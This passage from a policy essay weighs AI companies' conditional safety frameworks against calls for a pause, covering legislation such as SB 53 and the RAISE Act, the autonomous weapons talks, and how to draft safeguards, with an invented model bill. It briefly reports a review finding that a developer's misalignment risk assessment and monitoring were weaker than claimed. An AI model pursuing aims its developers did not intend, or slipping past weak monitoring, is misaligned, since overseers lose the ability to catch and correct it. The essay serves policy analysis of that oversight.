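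Mowshowitz makes this claim about legitimation more broadly. He says many people who feared AI saw the RSPs as an unofficial compromise, in which it was acceptable for a company to continue for now because it would slow down or stop if it could not meet its conditions. Ruben Bloom, also quoted there, was told in 2022 that he could worry less because Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Later, he heard the RSP given as the reason to worry less.

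This testimony is the most direct evidence that a framework reassured people who might otherwise have opposed the work. But these critics were looking back after a disappointment, and none of them describes giving up support for a pause because of the RSP. Some never believed in the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who had trusted it would probably feel betrayed. The people it reassured were also a small group who read such documents closely, although many of them worked in the field or advised those who did.

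### What companies do if a rival moves first

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its competitors. A clause it added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

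In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took nearly the same position a year later.

OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival does something specific, and it must say so when it lowers them. Google DeepMind never fully promised its safeguards. Anthropic now promises a modest set unconditionally and a stronger set only if others go along. But under these clauses, all three companies can carry on if a competitor behaves badly enough. This matters more than the differences in deciding whether a framework can replace a pause, because a pause would be most useful when competitors behave badly.

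If two companies each promise in their safety frameworks to be as careful as the other, both can be careful or both careless without breaking their word. A law that applies to both removes the second possibility. The same reasoning led the negotiators of the 1997 mine ban to refuse exceptions for individual states.

### Whether anyone can tell that a threshold is near

A conditional promise is only as reliable as the evidence used to decide when it applies. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July.

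METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, left out of the public version, suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

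The review partly supports the framework, because outside reviewers saw confidential material and published an unflattering verdict, which would not have happened if Anthropic had not published a risk report. But a safety case that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model, and the review gives little reason to expect a clear warning when that case fails. An if-then commitment depends on such a warning, unlike a halt that lasts until safety is shown.

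### The six-week delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training (pretraining) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

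No published threshold forced the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it either, and that the company had decided to require a higher standard than it had at the time. Anthropic held back a model nine months after dropping its promise to do so. In more than two years under that promise, it had never announced anything comparable. Supporters of version 3.0 can take this as a sign that the company's judgement matters more than its written commitments. But the delay may equally have resulted from outside pressure in a year of alarming AI incidents, and that pressure could fade.

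In a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a pause, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress that feeds into later models is not lost.

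In a second measure, which may matter more, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that continuing the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

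*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the same AI Futures model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would meanwhile carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months, and probably longer, since the gain per day shrinks as the wait grows. All these estimates come from one model of how AI progress might unfold, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

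They also measure only part of what the delay is for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, each model carries less risk, which a count of days doesn't measure. In the formula for fallback guidance, that benefit belongs in r, the share of harm a safeguard removes. Nobody outside the company can yet say how large it is.

People who want a halt were mostly unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 but now put the figure at 85, and argued that the only safe course was to stop the car. Lifland's group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China, because it doubts that a delay in the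 United States alone could make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed Amodei's proposals for legislation but called Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave Anthropic more credit. The reader noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer, which puts a company in a race at a disadvantage.

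None of these campaigners treated the delay as a reason to stop calling for a halt. They responded with figures for how little time it would gain, much like the warning that protected support for the carbon tax in the survey experiments. Unlike the participants who saw that warning, most people will have read that Anthropic delayed a model for safety's sake but will never see the estimate of two to three days.

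Some of the companies' own staff have also asked for more than the frameworks provide. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down rather than a pause, but people who thought their employers' voluntary policies were enough would have had little reason to sign.

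### Whether frameworks replaced laws or became laws

AI companies' safety frameworks shaped legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027.

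Under SB 53, each company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It may also weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, and a promise that appears only in the RSP may not be enforceable.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. It explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard, so their if-then commitment includes stopping. Signing is voluntary and the companies set the standard, but the European Commission can question it. The Commission's power to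 fine developers was due to begin in August 2026.

California lawmakers cited the frameworks as a reason to legislate. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that major developers already published frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, so reporting should be mandatory. Anthropic counts laws like this one among the successes of its own safety policy.

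Still, a stronger rule failed in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic had asked for the bill to rely less on enforcement before any harm occurred, and after amendments said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not say that the companies' frameworks made it unnecessary. SB 53, the framework law he signed a year later, contained no such ban, but it did not displace the stronger rule, which had already failed.

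New York gives critics a better case. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act with a rule against deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that removed the rule and brought the text close to California's law, which she said the act built on. The industry had also lobbied hard against the original, so it might have been weakened or vetoed anyway, but California's law gave her a ready-made, weaker alternative.

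Both of these stronger rules would have stopped the release of particular models, but neither was a pause, because a company could have gone on training others. In Congress, where any national halt would have to pass, the main obstacles have been fear of losing to China and a general dislike of regulation. There is little sign that members have cited voluntary frameworks as a reason to reject a halt.

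Anthropic now wants Congress to require something close to what the company once promised and then gave up. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is consistent with the company's reasoning in February, since a law would bind its competitors too. The law would still let any developer that met the conditions continue, and Lifland's group objects that nobody yet knows how to judge whether the safety improvements are good enough. The group would prefer limits on the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which inspectors could measure.

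A federal law could also stop the states from going further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a continuing debate in Washington over whether national rules should override state ones. Amodei argues that a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards and let states be stricter in most areas. If Congress instead made frameworks compulsory and barred the states from adding to them, a state legislature could no longer halt the training of dangerous models.

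## Writing safeguards that do not read as permission

A company's safety framework is in effect a licence it wrote for itself, which lets it carry on if it meets the conditions. Campaigners who want an activity stopped need even people who follow all their safeguards to understand that the activity ought to stop. Campaigners and diplomats have tried to achieve this through wording and the choice of who issues the text. Researchers appear to have tested only one of these methods in an experiment, so the evidence for the rest comes mostly from negotiations.

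### Disclaimers

The simplest approach is to state that the text endorses nothing. This is supposed to keep the text from legitimizing the technology and to give the author an answer when opponents of a ban quote it. IUCN's policy on synthetic biology included such a statement, but both supporters and critics of the technology still took the policy as encouragement.

Disclaimers work better on legal questions. Since 2014 governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that also contains the 1996 mine protocol. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS drafted the elements of a possible agreement. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group called them elements of an instrument "without prejudging its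 nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty.

On the group's last day in September 2026, Türkiye added a much more specific disclaimer. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. The delegate also said that "must" in a list of numbered paragraphs referred only to duties each state already had, and that nothing in the text limited states' research, development or industry.

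That statement will probably work, since nobody can now easily argue that Türkiye accepted new law. But Türkiye opposes a binding treaty, so its disclaimer protects weapons development from the safeguards. It also didn't stop others from using the text politically. Three days after the group adopted its report, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating the kind of treaty Türkiye opposes.

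Campaigners can be as precise as Türkiye by writing "Following these steps does not make the activity lawful." If they write only "This is not an endorsement," readers could still conclude that anyone who follows the steps may go ahead.

### Saying how much harm remains

Stating the harm that safeguards leave is meant to keep people from thinking that the problem is under control. It also keeps the remaining harm in view once the most visible part is gone. This is the device that has been tested in an experiment, where warning people that a green default was weak protected support for a carbon tax. But most people who hear about a safeguard never open the document that contains the warning.

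The Red Cross (ICRC) used the device in the autonomous weapons talks. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the group's draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, but warned that the lack of a ban on weapons that target people seriously weakened it. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it supplied a paragraph to fill the gap.

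The praise and the warning are in separate paragraphs, so a government can quote one without the other. Putting both in one sentence would be safer. The author also has to say which harm remains. A single percentage for the harm prevented by the 1963 test ban, for example, would have hidden the fact that the treaty reduced fallout but did not end the arms race.

### A default of "no"

Some drafters forbid an activity until a named body votes to allow it. The ban then doesn't end merely because someone has published rules that look adequate, and it is harder for a minister to adopt the rules and ignore the ban. The main clause of IUCN's draft moratorium was written this way, but members rejected the motion, so the clause was never tested.

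The CCW has the opposite default, which shows how much the default matters. Autonomous weapons remain legal, within the general laws of war, until every party agrees otherwise. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026), but a single objector could still block them. If the weapons were banned and lifting the ban needed consensus, the same veto would protect the ban.

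Governments can most easily set a default of "no" before an activity has powerful users. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the CCW's ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before those weapons were in wide use. But such a default binds only countries that stay in the treaty, as the departures from the mine ban showed.

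### An expiry date

An end date is meant to keep temporary safeguards from becoming a permanent substitute for a ban. It helps only if opponents of the ban would dislike what happens after that date.

Deadlines in the autonomous weapons talks have had no such consequence. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, already expected governments to miss that deadline. The expert group's mandate also ran out in 2026, and governments replaced it with a mandate for two more years of talks.

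An expiry date can even do harm if the safeguards lapse while the activity is still legal, because people lose their protection and the companies or armies that stalled benefit. The date therefore needs to come with a rule that the activity must stop when the safeguards expire.

### A different publisher

If a campaigner's name makes safeguards look like an admission that the activity can be done safely, another body could publish them. Little evidence supports this approach. The Sydney injecting room opened under another church's name, and the experiments on radical groups suggest that any benefit would go to whoever publishes the safeguards.

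With weapons, the obvious alternative publisher of safeguards is the army that uses them. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reported that, after 33 countries had called for a treaty, American officials preferred non-binding "best practices" for military AI. The Pentagon also had a directive requiring human judgement over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently removed a requirement about the judgement operators must be able to exercise. In June President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days.

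An organisation that publishes safeguards for an activity it also carries out can withdraw them when they become inconvenient. A supplier can likewise drop limits it has set on its products. Human Rights Watch reported that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, but that refusal binds no other company and lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps to it. An engineering society or a humanitarian organisation has less reason to withdraw its safeguards, but it cannot enforce them.

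### Two tiers in one treaty

If safeguards are published separately from the call for a ban, a minister can adopt the safeguards and drop the ban. Putting both in one instrument is meant to prevent this. The ICRC and many governments propose such an instrument for autonomous weapons.

The first tier of the proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. The second tier would restrict all other autonomous weapons. As ICRC (2026) describes it, this tier would limit the types of target, how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates, and the situations in which an army may use it, which should be ones without civilians present. People would have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in and switch it off.

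Under these rules, a ship's crew could probably set a gun to shoot down incoming missiles over an empty stretch of sea for an hour. A drone that searches a town for people who look like fighters would be illegal, even if its makers had tested it carefully.

The ICRC also wants to confine the permitted weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can change status. An army might borrow a civilian bus to move troops and then return it, and a weapon still searching for that bus would hit civilians.

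The two tiers don't contradict each other, because the ban and the licence apply to different weapons. The ICRC says openly that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, so the second tier isn't fallback guidance. It argues that these weapons are already in use, so the question is how to regulate them, and that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. The two-tier approach appeals to Stop Killer Robots partly for political reasons. More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and the campaign thought it could supply the central rules on human control. Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* lists the two-tier approach among the things states already agreed on. A ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would also have covered missile defences that navies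 have used for decades, and would probably have attracted far fewer governments.

### Whether the rules swallow the ban

One objection is that governments will move the weapons they want from the banned tier to the regulated one. An army that wants drones to kill soldiers could call them anti-vehicle drones and send them after trucks full of soldiers. The words "primarily designed" created a similar loophole in the 1996 mine protocol.

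The drafters tried to avoid repeating it. The chair recorded that the group had considered defining autonomous weapons by their purpose or primary function but had not done so. The test is what a system can do. The ban proposed by the ICRC likewise covers weapons "designed or used" so that a person's presence triggers them, so a harmless stated purpose would not exempt a weapon. But SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that a few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. That could leave weapons meant to injure people or destroy equipment outside both tiers.

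The draft's history gives the objection some support. By August 2026 its most important prohibition covered weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and those laws already forbid attacks with such weapons. The ban on targeting people was missing, as was the restriction to targets that are military by nature, which had been in versions from 2025. The draft still had detailed duties on testing and human control. Stop Killer Robots complained that the talks had come to focus on compliance with existing law and risked playing down human control more broadly.

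The rest of the story fits the objection less well, because the ban's opponents also weakened the rules. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report, relays a Washington Post investigation of the group's last day. American and Russian diplomats had clauses deleted that required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, asked users to consider ethics, and required people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The meeting was closed, with the UN cameras off and no civil society observers. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

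Washington and Moscow apparently wanted to limit both the ban and the regulated tier as much as possible. If they had wanted the regulated tier as a substitute for the ban, they would have had a reason to keep it credible.

### The review conference of November 2026

Starting on 16 November, the CCW's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The table shows the wording of the mandate through the week, according to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

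| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
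| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase that stood for the two tiers. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write a text, and governments will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the outcome would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

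Combining a ban with rules lets anyone who can block the ban block the rules too, as this outcome illustrates. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban alone has a 10 per cent chance, and that if it fails, separate rules have a 60 per cent chance of passing and remove a fifth of the harm. Expected harm is then 0.90 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.20), or about 0.79 of what it would be with neither. A package that passes whole or not at all would need a 21 per cent chance to do as well, about twice the chance of the ban alone. In Geneva, combining them probably lost little, because binding rules without a ban were not on offer either. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

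Supporters of a treaty have a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol, and a conference must follow if a majority of the 128 parties (65) agree. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, though agreeing to that is easier than defying Washington and Moscow. Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty made that way could keep both tiers intact, but the largest military powers would probably stay out.

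### An invented passage, rewritten

Everything in the two passages below is invented, including the numbers. A campaign group wants to stop AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) from controlling electricity grids. Its first attempt at safeguards reads like this:

> **Responsible deployment of AI agents in electricity grids**
>
> AI agents can benefit grid companies that use them responsibly. Before deployment, a company should test its agent in a simulator for 30 days. It should keep an engineer on duty who can switch the agent off, and it should report faults to the regulator within 24 hours. Companies that follow these steps can deploy with confidence. This guidance does not endorse any product.

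The group then redrafts it as a model bill:

> **AI Agents (Electricity Grids) Prohibition Bill**
>
> 1. No company may let an AI agent control any part of the electricity grid. Only a vote of Parliament can lift this ban.
>
> 2. A company that has not disconnected its agent is breaking section 1. Until it disconnects the agent, it must keep an engineer on duty who can switch the agent off, and report every fault to the regulator within 24 hours. Taking these steps does not make running the agent lawful.
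>
> 3. The duties in section 2 end on 30 June 2028. On that day the regulator must disconnect every agent still running.
>
> *Note: In trials, an engineer could have stopped three in ten of the failures that agents caused, but in the other seven the agent acted too fast for anyone to respond.*

The bill's old title and first sentence implied that the technology would be deployed, so the bill now opens with the ban. It says that only Parliament can lift the ban, because a regulator could otherwise do so by publishing a technical standard and declaring that companies had met it.

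The old disclaimer addressed whether the group favoured a particular product, which nobody was asking. The new one appears beside the duties and denies the conclusion readers are most likely to draw. The new version omits "can deploy with confidence" because that phrase promised safety the safeguards could not deliver.

The note reports the seven failures in the same sentence as the three successes, so an opponent who quotes the success rate has to leave out part of the sentence. The argument for the ban would be weaker if the engineer could have stopped nine in ten, but the group would still have to publish that result.

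The 30-day test was cut because it helps only companies that haven't yet connected an agent, and the group still hopes to stop them. Sánchez likewise allowed advising a wrongdoer only if the person had already decided to do wrong. The drawback is that a company that ignores the law and connects a new agent will get no advice on testing it. If many companies were likely to do that, the group could add the test to section 2 for any agent already running illegally.

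Without the end date, Parliament might leave section 2 in place for years as the rule companies follow in practice. The regulator must disconnect the agents on that date, so companies gain nothing by waiting for the duties to lapse.

The group chose not to have an engineering society publish the safeguards separately, because a minister could then adopt the society's document and ignore the bill. A minister can still try to split the bill. But the duties in section 2 apply only to companies that are breaking the ban in section 1, so anyone who removes the ban must also rewrite the safeguards.
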